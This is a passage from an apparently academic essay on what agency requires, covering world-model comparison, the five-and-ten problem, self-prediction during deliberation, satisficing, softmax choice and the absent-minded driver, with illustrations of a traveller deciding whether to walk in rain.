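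They are right about the register, but they stretch the word "copying" to cover both building a complete second model of the world and reading a number without destroying it. Many chess programs compare moves without building a second board. They keep a single board in memory, make a candidate move on it, score the position, and take the move back before trying another. They do keep a few details for reversing the move, such as which piece it captured.

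Reversal alone isn't enough, because undoing every step of a calculation also undoes the result. The program has to copy the score to a place that the reversal doesn't touch. So it always copies something, but perhaps only one number per move. Deliberation requires the starting information to still be available after the first run, and the first result to still be available after the second. The register example seems to support this weaker claim, rather than the claim that an agent must duplicate its whole world-model for every action.

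### What "separate" has to mean

The simplest arrangement is for the agent to run parallel copies of the model, each in its own memory, but memory use then grows with the number of actions. Reusing a single workspace saves memory, but the agent has to reset it before each run. If the traveller imagines walking through the rain and doesn't reset the books to dry, the imagined bus ride starts with wet books and scores −10 instead of 0. A simple check is to run the actions in the opposite order. If the scores change, one run is affecting the next.

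Other methods calculate something once and use it for several actions. A traveller choosing between walking with and without an umbrella needs only one estimate of the chance of rain. Sharing calculations can greatly reduce the computation needed when different plans pass through the same situations. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the size that Richens and colleagues used in their test, a planner can work out the best action in each state with one step left, use those values to work out the best action with two steps left, and so on. Planning ten steps this way takes $20 \times 5 \times 10 = 1{,}000$ calculations, compared with the 9.8 million sequences above. The method gives every opening action its own score without keeping a separate copy of the world for each plan.

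"Separate" should mean not that the models are stored in different places, but that changing the action in one run doesn't change the result of another, and that each result stays tied to the action that produced it. Adlam and colleagues describe how an agent could lose the tie between action and result. If a quantum agent applies two actions at once, in equal superposition, to a single copy of a state, it gets the sum of the two results. The sum is the same in either order, so it doesn't show which action led to which result. A traveller who has written −3 and 0 on two unlabelled slips of paper likewise knows that one option is better but not which one.

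Separate models can still be strongly correlated, and usually they should be. If the traveller compares actions by imagining particular mornings, they should use the same imagined weather for both. Otherwise walking may come out ahead only because it happened to get the drier mornings. Adlam and colleagues deny that a quantum circuit deliberates on separate world-models when the parts that hold the models are entangled, meaning they are correlated in ways no classical system could be. Correlation can't be the whole reason, because acting on one of two entangled parts doesn't change the statistics of the other part taken by itself. They also need the point that the results can't be read off and compared one by one.

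### Conditioning and intervening

The models should differ only in the action and its effects. This is easy to get wrong because people's actions tend to correlate with things that the actions don't cause.

Suppose that the traveller usually walks on dry days. Here is their record for 100 mornings on which the forecast gave an 0.8 chance of rain:

| | Rain | Dry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walked | 4 | 16 | 20 |
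| Took the bus | 76 | 4 | 80 |

One way to evaluate walking is to *condition* on it, which means looking only at the mornings when the traveller walked. It rained on 4 of those 20, so the chance of rain drops to 0.2 and walking is worth $5 - 10 \times 0.2 = +3$. The other way is to *intervene*, which means setting the action to walking and leaving the causes of the weather alone. The chance of rain stays at 0.8, and walking is worth −3. In the usual notation,

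$$P(\text{rain} \mid \text{walk}) = 0.2, \qquad P(\text{rain} \mid do(\text{walk})) = 0.8.$$

The bus is worth 0 on either method, so conditioning favours walking and intervening favours the bus. Intervening is right here, because a traveller who chose by conditioning would walk on all 100 mornings, get wet on 80 and average −3. The +3 applied to someone who looked at the sky before deciding, so it no longer holds if they walk regardless.

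A traveller who intervenes should still take account of the sky. If they see no clouds, they should lower the chance of rain in both models, and walking may then be the better choice. Once they know everything their habit depends on, intervening and conditioning agree, because the decision to walk gives them no further evidence about the weather. Defenders of conditioning rely on this to argue that agents who know their own motives will rarely go wrong. But it doesn't help someone whose habits respond to cues they haven't noticed, like a slight smell of rain.

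Adlam and colleagues' formula uses the probability of an outcome given an action, which could mean either conditioning on the action or intervening to set it. Their copying procedure is an intervention, because each copy inherits the 0.8 whichever action the agent sets in it.

### The five-and-ten problem

Conditioning has a worse problem when an agent knows what it will do. The standard formula for a conditional probability divides by the probability of the condition. If the agent is certain that it won't walk, that probability is zero, so the formula can't give walking a score.

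*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, describes a stranger failure, in which the agent does get a score for the action it won't take, but an absurd one. The agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. It knows its own program and what each choice pays. The program searches for a proof of the form "if I take the $5, I get $x$, and if I take the $10, I get $y$". If it finds one in which $x$ is larger than $y$, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. One would expect it to find no such proof and take the $10.

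The trouble starts with the logician's "if". In standard logic, "if P, then Q" counts as true whenever P is false. So "if I take the $10, I get $0" is true of any agent that doesn't take the $10. Now let $S$ be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0", and follow the steps:

1. Suppose that $S$ is provable. Then the agent, given enough time, finds the proof and takes the $5, as its program requires.
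2. In that case both halves of $S$ are true. The agent gets $5 for the $5 bill, and it doesn't take the $10.
3. So if $S$ is provable, $S$ is true. The agent can prove this conditional too, because it knows its own program.
4. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, states that a system that can prove "if $S$ is provable, then $S$ is true" can also prove $S$.
5. So $S$ is provable, and an agent that searches for long enough takes the $5.

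Everything the agent has proved is true. It takes the $5 because it has proved $S$, and taking the $5 makes $S$ true. More thinking doesn't help, because the agent finds the proof by searching for a long time.

This program is a little biased towards the $5, because it takes that bill when it finds a proof. A fairer program would look for any proof that assigns a value to both bills, then take the better one. In a simple world, the agent finds a short, genuine proof first and gets the $10. But spurious proofs can also be short, and they don't get much longer as the world becomes harder to predict, so in a complicated enough world the agent may find a spurious one first.

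People don't seem to make this mistake. Someone who is sure of taking the $10 may think they would take the $5 only if they had gone blind. This prediction is silly but harmless, because it still makes the $5 look worse. The formal agent makes its silly prediction about the better option and has no way to find out that the prediction is wrong.

The agent also has two scores with the right labels, but I don't think they are enough to meet the comparison condition. The score for the $10 is based on the agent not taking it, so that score depends on the result of the comparison it was meant to inform.

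### Proposed repairs

*Embedded Agency* gives two reasons why making the agent uncertain about its own actions often fails to solve the problem, even though such uncertainty is realistic because no machine can be sure that its hardware will work. First, an agent that is 95% confident of facing the five-and-ten problem can go through the same reasoning within that 95%. Second, the uncertainty can make the agent consider the wrong scenario. Suppose that an agent nearly always takes the left path, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It has a well-defined probability of going right, but when it considers doing so, it imagines being damaged, expects disaster, and goes left without knowing what is down the right-hand path.

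*Epsilon-exploration* instead gives the agent experience by having it take each action with a small probability, at times it must not be able to predict. An agent that has occasionally taken the $10 knows the payoff from doing so. The same failure and attempted fix also appear in systems that use probabilities instead of proofs. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* concerns agents that get their probabilities for mathematical statements from a simulated market of traders. A trader can bet heavily that a good action would turn out badly, and the resulting price deters the agent from taking it. Because the bet counts only if the agent takes the action, the trader loses no money and can repeat the bet in the next round. Occasional exploration would make the trader lose money on these bets.

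But an action can have different consequences when it is a rare surprise than when it is a settled choice. *Embedded Agency* describes an applicant for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character. The interviewer would never hire someone who would steal routinely, but might not foresee a theft that even the thief could not have predicted. Such a theft may also go unpunished, so an agent that explores by occasionally stealing could wrongly conclude that routine stealing is profitable.

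A related repair is called "playing chicken with the universe". If the agent ever proves that it won't take some action, it immediately takes that action. As long as its proofs are sound, it can therefore never prove in advance that it will avoid an action, which blocks the route to the spurious proof. But the rule doesn't explain what the untaken action would have led to. *Two issues with playing chicken with the universe* gives the example of an agent that takes the $5 and imagines taking the $10 instead.

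Soares and Fallenstein, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think a theory of *counterpossibles*, or suppositions about logical impossibilities, is missing. If a program always outputs 5, then "this program outputs 10" is a contradiction, like "7 is even", but the agent still needs to reason sensibly about what would follow from it. They discuss two attempts, one using graphical models and the other using proof search.

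*A Possible Resolution To Spurious Counterfactuals* proposes the repair closest to intervening, which is that an agent must not infer an action's value from the fact that it chose the action. A follow-up post, *Exploring decision theories with counterfactuals and dynamic*, replaces the agent's proofs about its own program with explicit counterfactual reasoning. In the simplest version, the agent treats the payout as a function of the bill and evaluates it at 5 to get 5, then at 10 to get 10.

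This works well for two bills on a table, but somebody has to separate the agent from the rest of the world. *Embedded Agency* points out that whoever writes down the problem has already done this, whereas an agent inside the world can't observe the function that connects its actions to the results. The separation is also less clear if the world contains a second machine running the same program, because it is unclear whether an agent that supposes it takes the $10 should suppose that the other machine does too.

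### Probabilities for one's own choices

If certainty about one's own choice can cause this much trouble, perhaps a deliberating agent should have no opinion about what it will choose. Some philosophers hold roughly this view, which Isaac Levi summarised by saying that deliberation crowds out prediction. On their account, a traveller who is still deciding whether to walk can't sensibly be 70% confident that they will.

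Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that the probabilities people assign to their own actions play no role in their decisions. The expected-utility formula contains the probability of rain if the traveller walks, but not the probability that the traveller walks. He also argued that betting, a standard way to measure how strongly someone believes something, can't measure these probabilities. Suppose that walking is worth −3, the bus is worth 0, and somebody offers the traveller a bet that pays 10 if they walk. Buying the bet and then walking is better than taking the bus as long as the bet costs less than 7. Paying up to 7 for a prize of 10 normally indicates 70% confidence. But the same traveller would pay up to 97 for a prize of 100, and nothing for a prize of 2. These prices depend on how much it takes to make the traveller walk, not on how likely they thought they were to walk.

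Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, distinguishes two theses. The weak thesis is that deliberators must regard each of their options as a serious possibility, meaning that nothing they fully believe rules it out. The strong thesis is that they shouldn't assign probabilities to their options. To support the strong thesis, Levi considers a bet on the option the traveller prefers, taking the bus. The traveller can make sure of winning, so they should pay any price up to the full prize. If betting prices measure belief, they are then certain that they will take the bus. By the weak thesis, the bus is now their only option, so they have no alternatives to compare using the rules of rational choice. Levi considers such probabilities useless for deliberation, but not contradictory.

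Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, examines these arguments and finds that they don't rule out self-prediction. When the offer of a bet changes how likely the event is, the bet is a bad measure of belief, but the belief may still exist. Alan Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, gives the example of being highly confident that he'll fall asleep tonight, though he would be much less confident if a million dollars depended on it. Levi replies that a bet measures belief properly only when the agent isn't deciding about the act, so it can't show what a deliberator believes. This reply seems to me to favour neither side much, because it explains why the bet fails to measure the belief but doesn't show that there was no belief to measure.

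Hájek also denies that the probabilities are useless. Someone weighing two job offers may well think they are more likely to accept one after the dean raises its salary by $10,000, even though they haven't decided yet. In some cases, the probability of an act also bears on its value. Hájek cites Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation, in which agents repeatedly revise the probabilities of their own options, raising those of options that look better than their current mixture of options.

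To see how this could matter, suppose that the traveller has a friend who leaves an umbrella by the door on the mornings when they expect the traveller to walk. The friend can read the traveller's inclinations, so the chance of finding an umbrella equals the traveller's own current probability of walking, $q$. If an umbrella keeps the books perfectly dry, walking is worth

$$5 - 10 \times 0.8 \times (1-q) = -3 + 8q.$$

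A traveller who starts at $q = 0.5$ values walking at +1, leans further towards it, and ends up walking, while one who starts at $q = 0.2$ values it at −1.4 and ends up taking the bus. Spohn's formula is still correct, but the traveller can't estimate the chance of getting wet that it requires without some view about what they will do.

James Joyce, another critic of Levi, thinks that agents need beliefs about their own acts to see themselves as causing those acts. Joyce regards these beliefs as self-fulfilling, so that in deciding to walk one comes to believe, correctly, that one will. Yet Joyce also holds that it is always a fallacy to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should", and that deliberators may ignore evidence about what they are likely to do. (The umbrella traveller doesn't commit this fallacy. For them, being likely to walk is evidence about the umbrella, not a merit of walking.)

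In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (2019), Liu and Price conclude that Joyce and Levi mostly disagree about words, since Joyce counts a half-formed intention as a kind of belief and Levi doesn't. They trace Levi's position to Frank Ramsey, who noted in 1929 that a person can have a degree of belief in $q$ given $p$ without a definite degree of belief in $p$, when they can make $p$ true or false. The traveller needs only that conditional degree of belief in the ordinary case, where nobody is anticipating the choice.

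In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price (2019) also answer Hájek's complaint that it would be odd for probabilities to vanish when deliberation begins and reappear when it ends. They compare the deliberating agent to a detective, Marple, who was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it, found new evidence over lunch, and is now thinking it over in the garden. Reporting her as 75% confident would be misleading, and she has no new figure yet. Such gaps are harmless and common in anyone who takes time to think.

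Liu and Price's deeper reason is that people normally answer questions about their own minds by thinking about the world rather than themselves. They consider the weather, for example, when asked whether they believe it is raining. If the owner of a guesthouse asks a guest, "Will you have toast, and do you expect to order toast today?", the second part only repeats the first, because the guest answers both by thinking about toast. Liu and Price accept that one could store an old probability, or carry a phone that predicts one's orders, and call the result a belief. But they doubt that it would be the guest's own belief in the sense that matters, because the guest, unlike the phone, takes responsibility for the order.

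I find this persuasive about present choices, but it doesn't extend to later ones. Vavova, in a reply to Hájek, states the disputed thesis in terms of *taking into account* predictions about what one is likely to do. In that form, the thesis would be bad advice if it covered later behaviour. A traveller who always dawdles and misses the bus should include the dawdling in the model of taking the bus. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) likewise concludes that deliberation leaves some room for self-prediction, but it also raises the question of whether people can treat their own future choices as given without disowning responsibility for them.

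### Must the options seem open?

Hájek objects to Levi's weak thesis, which is more modest and sounds nearly undeniable. It implies that nobody can deliberate about whether to walk while certain that they will take the bus. Hájek points out that a diner who is certain they will choose the red wine may still be able to choose the white.

Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, develops this by distinguishing whether an outcome is uncertain from whether it depends on one's decision. Someone with a genetic condition may have a 30% chance of a terminal illness that nothing they do can affect, so the outcome is uncertain but there is nothing to decide. Conversely, someone can be certain that they will marry their partner because they are certain of what they will decide, but it would be absurd for them to conclude that they needn't decide.

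To answer the possible objection that such people are certain only because they have already decided, Hieronymi describes someone whose trusted friend correctly predicts that they will adopt a child. The person believes the friend, but doesn't yet see the reasons as the friend expects and still has to decide. As they make up their mind, their confidence in the friend should only grow.

This seems right, and it fits the account of separate models. To compare two actions, an agent must be able to set each one in a model and see what depends on it, but it doesn't have to be in doubt about which it will take. An agent that instead conditions on its actions can't evaluate one to which it gives zero probability, because that would mean dividing by zero. It needs either some doubt about its choice or conditional probabilities that it doesn't calculate by division, which Hájek prefers. How uncertain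 an agent must be about its choice in order to deliberate therefore depends partly on how it evaluates its options.

### A model that includes its owner

Adlam and colleagues define a world-model as including the agent's own place in the world. But the model can't include everything about the agent. As *Embedded Agency* puts it, "An agent can't fit inside its own head." A machine with 100 bits of memory has $2^{100}$ possible states. If it sets aside 60 bits for a model of itself, the model has only $2^{60}$ states, so each must represent about a trillion states of the machine on average.

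Adding more memory doesn't help, because the new memory is also part of the machine. Chris Fields, James Glazebrook and Michael Levin proved a general result of this kind in *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* (*Entropy*, 2024). They use a very general model of physical interaction, so the theorem isn't limited to brains or computers. It shows that a system can't get a complete representation of itself by adding a higher-level component to observe, represent or control the rest, however capable that component is. They conclude that self-representation is at best heuristic, and that systems can't in general test their models of themselves.

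Prediction can be difficult even when size isn't a problem. A model that reproduced all of the agent's deliberation would contain an agent consulting a model, which would contain another agent, and so on without end. And an agent that learned the model's prediction could do the opposite. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) suggests that nobody can always predict a free chooser, even with full information and even if the chooser doesn't act at random. For groups of agents that reason about each other, *Embedded Agency* mentions a mathematical solution called reflective oracles. These are idealised devices that answer questions about machines that can consult the same device. Ordinary computers can't answer such questions in general.

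A model can still include a simplified version of its owner. The traveller's model needs to contain their location, their walking speed and the books in their bag, but it can leave out nearly everything that goes on in their brain. It can even leave out how they decide whether to walk, because once they set their action to walking, the model doesn't have to predict that choice. In a plan with several steps, the traveller does have to predict their own later choices, but a rough assumption is often enough, such as that they will get off at the right stop.

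## Selecting a single best action

After comparing walking with taking the bus, the traveller has a score for each action. To meet the selection condition, they must also choose one, and that choice must cause them to carry it out. A route planner on a phone can rank the two journeys and recommend one, but the user still has to make the journey.

### From verdict to movement

An action can match a decision by coincidence. If the traveller decides to take the bus and a crowd at the stop then pushes them aboard, they end up on the bus without having acted on their decision.

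Someone can have several reasons for doing the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives the example of Larry, who goes to the barber for a haircut but might also want a cream soda sold there. Either desire would give him a reason to go. Donald Davidson, who pioneered the modern causal theory of action, held that the desire that explains the trip is the one that caused it. By the same reasoning, a traveller who works out that the bus is better, but boards it only because a friend waves from the window, hasn't acted on the comparison.

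Davidson also saw that being caused by a desire and a belief isn't enough to make a movement intentional. He imagined a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief gave him a reason to loosen his grip and also caused it to loosen, but he never chose to let go and didn't do so intentionally. Philosophers call this deviant causation.

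The climber never decides which action is best, so he already fails the selection condition. But suppose he does conclude that letting go is best, and his horror at this conclusion makes his hands shake and lose their grip before he can act on it. His decision has then caused the matching movement, but he still hasn't carried it out, because the shaking wasn't guided by what he decided. His hands would have shaken in the same way if he had decided to shout a warning first, or if the rope had been stickier than he expected.

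Philosophers have proposed fixing this by requiring that the movement be sensitive to such differences, that the agent guide the movement while it is under way (Harry Frankfurt's proposal), or that the intention be the movement's immediate cause. These proposals aim at a full definition of intentional action, which Davidson doubted anyone could give. The selection condition is only a necessary condition, so it just has to exclude the climber. The kind of intervention used to compare actions can do this, by changing the verdict, leaving everything else alone, and checking whether the behaviour changes to fit. If an engineer swaps the two scores in a delivery robot's memory, the robot should take the other route. The climber fails this test because many different verdicts would produce the same tremor.

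In another of Davidson's examples, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The man didn't kill his victim intentionally, because events didn't follow his plan. But he met the selection condition, because he decided to shoot and his decision controlled the shooting. He got the result he wanted by luck, just as Russell and Norvig's pedestrian came to harm by luck.

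### Ties and options that resist ranking

If two actions share the highest score, neither is *the* best one. Buridan's ass, a donkey standing between two equally good piles of hay, starves because it has no reason to prefer either. An agent can avoid this by picking arbitrarily, for example by taking whichever action comes first on the list. Adlam and colleagues call arbitrary picking undesirable when two operations in a quantum circuit do equally well, but an ordinary agent loses nothing by it. If agency required a uniquely best action, a shopper choosing among identical tins couldn't exercise it.

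When two actions are almost equally good, choosing between them can take too long. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport showed that a device that makes a yes-or-no decision from a continuously varying input can't be guaranteed to finish within any fixed time. When the input is very close to the dividing line, the device may hover between the two answers. Engineers can make long delays extremely rare, but they can't rule them out, even in a very well-built selector.

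Two options may not be equally good even though neither is better. Suppose the traveller has two job offers, one as a teacher and one in an orchestra, and prefers neither. If the jobs were exactly tied, an extra £100 a year for teaching would make the traveller prefer it. If the traveller still has no preference after the rise, the jobs weren't tied. A sceptic could reply that the traveller does have a preference and hasn't discovered it yet. But if the traveller really has no preference and the jobs aren't tied, no single set of utilities can represent how they compare, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

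The traveller can still choose sensibly by picking an option that no other option beats. This rules out teaching without the rise, because teaching with it is better, and leaves either of the other two jobs. But a traveller who holds the better-paid teaching job might swap it for the orchestra, and later swap the orchestra for teaching at the old salary. Neither swap is for a worse job, but together they cost £100 a year. To avoid this, the traveller has to remember which jobs they have given up and refuse any job that is worse than one of those.

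### Stopping at good enough

The economist Herbert Simon argued in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that real people and organisations lack the information and computing power to find the best option. He proposed that they instead use an aspiration level, which divides outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory. Someone selling a house, for example, sets an acceptable price and takes the first offer that reaches it. The aspiration level rises when good offers come easily and falls when they are scarce. Simon later called this satisficing.

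Suppose the traveller will accept anything worth at least 0. They consider walking, which is worth −3, and reject it. They then consider the bus, which is now worth +1 because they can read on the way, and take it without considering the tram, which would have been worth +3. They have chosen the best of the options they considered, so they fail the selection condition only if it also covers options they didn't consider.

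It would be unreasonable for the condition to go that far, because looking takes time. If the traveller thinks there is a 0.3 chance that the tram is worth +3 and otherwise expects it to be useless, investigating it gains them 2 points three times in ten, or 0.6 on average. If the ten minutes this takes are worth more than 0.6, they should settle for the bus. But this calculation also takes time, and so would working out whether to do it. At some point an agent has to stop without having calculated that stopping is best. Levine calls the assumption of unlimited computation a serious drawback of viewing agents as utility maximisers.

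A harder case is a satisficer who knows that the tram is better but takes the bus because it is good enough. The best answer is that the selection condition requires an *ability* to do the best action. This satisficer can take the tram and would do so if they cared more about the difference. A less successful answer is that they assign a utility of 1 to every satisfactory outcome and 0 to the rest, so that the bus and the tram tie. This doesn't always work under uncertainty, because someone who settles for an 80% chance of a satisfactory journey when a 95% chance is available isn't maximising those utilities.

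### Choosing with limited precision

Adlam and colleagues allow an agent to choose at random in proportion to expected utility. Taken literally, this rule fails when an expected utility is negative. If walking has an expected utility of −3 and the bus +1, the total is −2, so the bus would have a probability of −0.5 and walking 1.5. Adding 10 to both utilities makes the probabilities valid, and the agent then chooses the bus 11 times in 18. Adding 20 instead gives a different probability, even though neither change affects how much better the bus is.

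The softmax rule avoids this problem. It gives action $A_i$, with expected utility $E_i$, the probability

$$P(A_i) = \frac{e^{\beta E_i}}{\sum_k e^{\beta E_k}},$$

where $\beta$ is the precision of the choice. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding the same number to all of them changes nothing. For the traveller, the difference is 4, and the probability of taking the bus is $1/(1+e^{-4\beta})$.

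| Precision $\beta$ | Chance of taking the bus | Average loss from wrong choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 0.48 |
| 1 | 98% | 0.07 |
| 2 | 99.97% | 0.001 |

At zero precision, the traveller chooses either option with equal probability. As precision increases, the probability that they take the better option approaches 1. Precision is meaningful only relative to the scale of the utilities, since doubling every utility has the same effect as doubling $\beta$.

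The rule makes serious mistakes rarer than trivial ones. With a precision of 1, a traveller choosing between two actions that differ by 0.1 picks the worse one about 48% of the time, but loses only 0.05 on average. The average loss is largest when the actions differ by about 1.28, where it reaches 0.28.

Behaviour alone doesn't show whether mistakes come from comparing actions or from selecting one. One traveller could calculate the scores perfectly but sometimes choose the lower-scoring action, which is a problem with selection. Another could add random errors to the scores and then always choose the action with the higher result, which is a problem with comparison. If the errors have a suitable distribution, both travellers follow the softmax rule exactly.

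### The absent-minded driver

In the cases so far, randomness has only made the agent's choices worse, but *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a case in which it improves them. Before setting off, a driver plans the journey home along a motorway with two exits. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and the second leads home, worth 4. Passing both means a night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and the driver won't remember whether they have already passed one.

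The driver therefore can't follow the plan "continue, then exit". If they always exit, they get 0, and if they always continue, they get 1. But if they continue with probability $p$ at each exit, they get home with probability $p(1-p)$ and reach the motel with probability $p^2$, so the plan is worth

$$4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2.$$

Tossing a coin at each exit gives an expected utility of 1.25. The best value of $p$ is 2/3, which gives 4/3. A driver who uses this value gets home on only two nights in nine, but no available plan has a higher expected utility.

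The driver has to randomise afresh at each exit. Tossing a coin once in the bar, to decide between always exiting and always continuing, can only average the payoffs of those two plans, 0 and 1. Piccione and Rubinstein also prove that randomising can be strictly better than every fixed plan only for agents who can't tell apart two points on the same path. If the driver could leave a note on the dashboard after passing the first exit, randomising would be unnecessary.

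Once on the road, the driver seems to have a reason to change the plan, even though they always knew they would reach an exit. Suppose they planned always to continue. At an exit, they think it equally likely to be the first or the second, so leaving seems to be worth $0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 4 = 2$, which is better than the motel. The random plan has the same problem. The driver reaches the second exit two-thirds as often as the first, so at an exit they should be 60% confident that it is the first. If they now choose a new probability of continuing, to use from here on, the best choice is 1/3 instead of 2/3.

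Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that the considerations in the bar and on the road differ, but that there is no paradox. If the driver decides only about the present exit and assumes they follow the original plan at the other one, leaving is worth $0.4 \times 4 = 1.6$. Continuing is worth 2 if this is the first exit and 1 if it is the second, so its expected value is also 1.6, and the driver has no reason to depart from the plan.

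This means that leaving and continuing are tied, but breaking the tie arbitrarily does harm here. A driver who always takes the first action on the list gets 0 or 1 instead of 4/3, although each choice on its own was as good as the alternative. For agents like this, the selection condition has to apply to policies. The driver selects the policy of continuing with probability 2/3 and can carry it out reliably, even though nobody can predict what they will do at a particular exit.

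Few people are this forgetful, but a computer program can face the same problem. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, give the example of a recommendation program that runs on many phones and can't communicate between them for a day. If every copy follows the same fixed rule, all users see the same content and the program learns very little, so it does better to randomise on each phone. They also prove that finding the best policy in such problems is NP-hard, which means no method can solve every case efficiently unless P = NP. This holds even when the agent can't distinguish any of its decision points and no path has more than three steps. With perfect recall, an agent can find the best policy in time that grows only moderately with the size of the decision tree, though the tree may be enormous.

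### What the utility theorem shows

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s how numbers like the driver's payoffs of 0, 1 and 4 can be derived from preferences. Their theorem concerns lotteries, which assign probabilities to outcomes, and it assumes four axioms. The agent can compare any two lotteries (completeness). If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C (transitivity). Its preferences don't reverse abruptly when probabilities change slightly (continuity). Mixing two lotteries with a third in the same proportion doesn't change which of the two it prefers (independence). If the agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function such that it prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility.

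We can find the driver's utility function by assigning 0 to the disastrous area and 1 to home, then offering the driver a choice between the motel for certain and a gamble that leads either home or to the disastrous area. If the driver is indifferent when the chance of getting home is 1/4, the motel has a utility of 1/4. Multiplying all three utilities by 4 gives the payoffs in the story, which are 0, 1 and 4. The theorem fixes utilities only up to a choice of zero and unit, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit, so using 10, 11 and 14 instead would not change the driver's preferences.

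The driver's preference for randomising doesn't violate the independence axiom. The axiom implies that a mixture of "disastrous area" and "motel" can't be better than the motel alone, but randomising at each exit also gives the driver a chance of getting home.

It is less clear why an agent should satisfy the axioms. Levine mentions the usual argument for transitivity, which is that an agent with circular preferences will pay for a series of trades that leaves it with what it started with and less money. Competition may therefore favour agents without such preferences. The argument gives less support to completeness, because someone who can't rank two jobs can decline to swap them.

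Even when the axioms hold, the theorem shows only that an observer can describe the agent's preferences *as if* it maximised expected utility, not that the agent assigns utilities, multiplies them by probabilities or compares the totals. The description fits the two-square vacuum cleaner, which does none of these things. A softmax traveller does calculate and compare expected utilities, but takes the bus one morning and walks the next with the same information, so their choices don't reveal a consistent ranking. The theorem is therefore not a test of whether a system meets the selection condition.

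We also cannot tell from an agent's choices alone what it is comparing. Levine notes that, without further assumptions, the same behaviour fits many combinations of world-model and goal. The original traveller avoids walking because rain is likely. Another traveller might put the chance of rain at only 0.3 but value getting wet at −20. The walk is then worth $5 - 6 = -1$ to them, so they also take the bus.

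### What "reliably" requires

A good golfer who misses an easy putt was still able to sink it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) uses this case against the simple view that being able to do something means you would succeed if you tried, since the golfer tried and missed. Conversely, someone who rolls a six with a fair die was in one sense able to do so, but had no control over the result. Success on one occasion is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the kind of ability that selection requires.

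The philosopher Romy Jaster's account fits this better. In simplified form, someone has an ability if they succeed in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which they intend to. This makes sense of Adlam and colleagues' distinction between being able to perform the best action reliably and being certain to perform it every time. It also explains why the shaking climber isn't reliable, since in most similar situations a fit of nerves would produce something other than what he had decided on.

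The ability also has to be general. A trained tennis player who is miles from a court has the general ability to serve, but not the specific ability to serve there. If the selection condition required the specific ability, a traveller would stop being an agent under general anaesthetic. The condition should also apply to a range of decisions rather than to each one separately. Someone who is terrified of buses may conclude every morning that taking the bus is best and never manage to board it. Their verdict doesn't control this action, but they are still an agent if their verdicts control most of what they do.

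These allowances make the selection condition weaker than its original wording suggests. In a high enough proportion of relevant situations, the system must be able to choose an action or policy that it doesn't rank below any other it has considered, and this choice must cause and guide the corresponding behaviour. The system doesn't need a uniquely best action, a complete ranking or an exhaustive search, and it may sometimes make mistakes or settle for a lower-ranked option.

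No single percentage defines how often an agent must choose the best action, because some mistakes are far more serious than others. A traveller who takes the slightly worse of two good routes 40% of the time still chooses well enough, but one who steps in front of a bus one morning in a hundred does not.

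## Accounts on which agents need not deliberate

A thirsty person who drinks from the glass in front of them hasn't compared any options, but drinking is still something they do, unlike a hiccup, which just happens to them. Several accounts of agency start from simple acts like this, and on most of them a creature can be an agent without ever working out what its alternatives would lead to.

### A reason and a cause

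The standard theory of action, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it, grew out of Davidson's work. On this theory, an action is intentional if the agent's mental states make sense of it and cause it in the right way. "In the right way" is needed because a climber's desire to drop his partner might make him so nervous that he loosens his grip without intending to. An agent, on this theory, is a being whose desires, beliefs and intentions can cause its movements in the right way.

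Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, illustrates Davidson's version with someone flipping a light switch. The person favours lighting the room and believes that flipping the switch will do it. The favourable attitude can be a desire, an urge, a moral view or a social convention. The attitude and the belief together are the reason for the action, and the onset of one of them causes the action. The person needn't have considered alternatives such as lighting a candle or staying in the dark.

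The theory also covers things people do by accident. If the light alerts a burglar, the person has alerted the burglar unintentionally. This still counts as their action because they did it by intentionally turning on the light.

The belief about the switch is a small prediction, so the standard theory requires at least a small part of a world-model. But it doesn't require the person to compare actions, and flipping the switch doesn't have to be the best thing to do. A defender of the three conditions can reply that the theory explains single actions, whereas the conditions concern what a being is *able* to do. The person at the switch could have compared two options, even though they didn't.

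A real counterexample would be a creature that acts for reasons but can never compare two options. Perhaps it knows only one way to satisfy each desire, and the desire triggers that action. If such a creature has genuine desires and beliefs, it is an agent on the standard theory but not in the strict sense. Davidson would probably have denied that it has them, because he thought they require language, and a creature with language can presumably consider alternatives. Philosophers who attribute beliefs to animals more freely can't avoid the disagreement between the two accounts this way.

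### Habit and skill

A driver on a familiar road makes hundreds of small corrections without thinking about them. Jazz musicians respond to each other just as effortlessly, as do people in conversation. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and others call this skilled coping, and argue that it involves no mental representations. An explanation that gave the driver a separate representation for every turn of the wheel would be clumsy and would require a lot of processing. The driver's dispositions and the road seem to explain the steering well enough.

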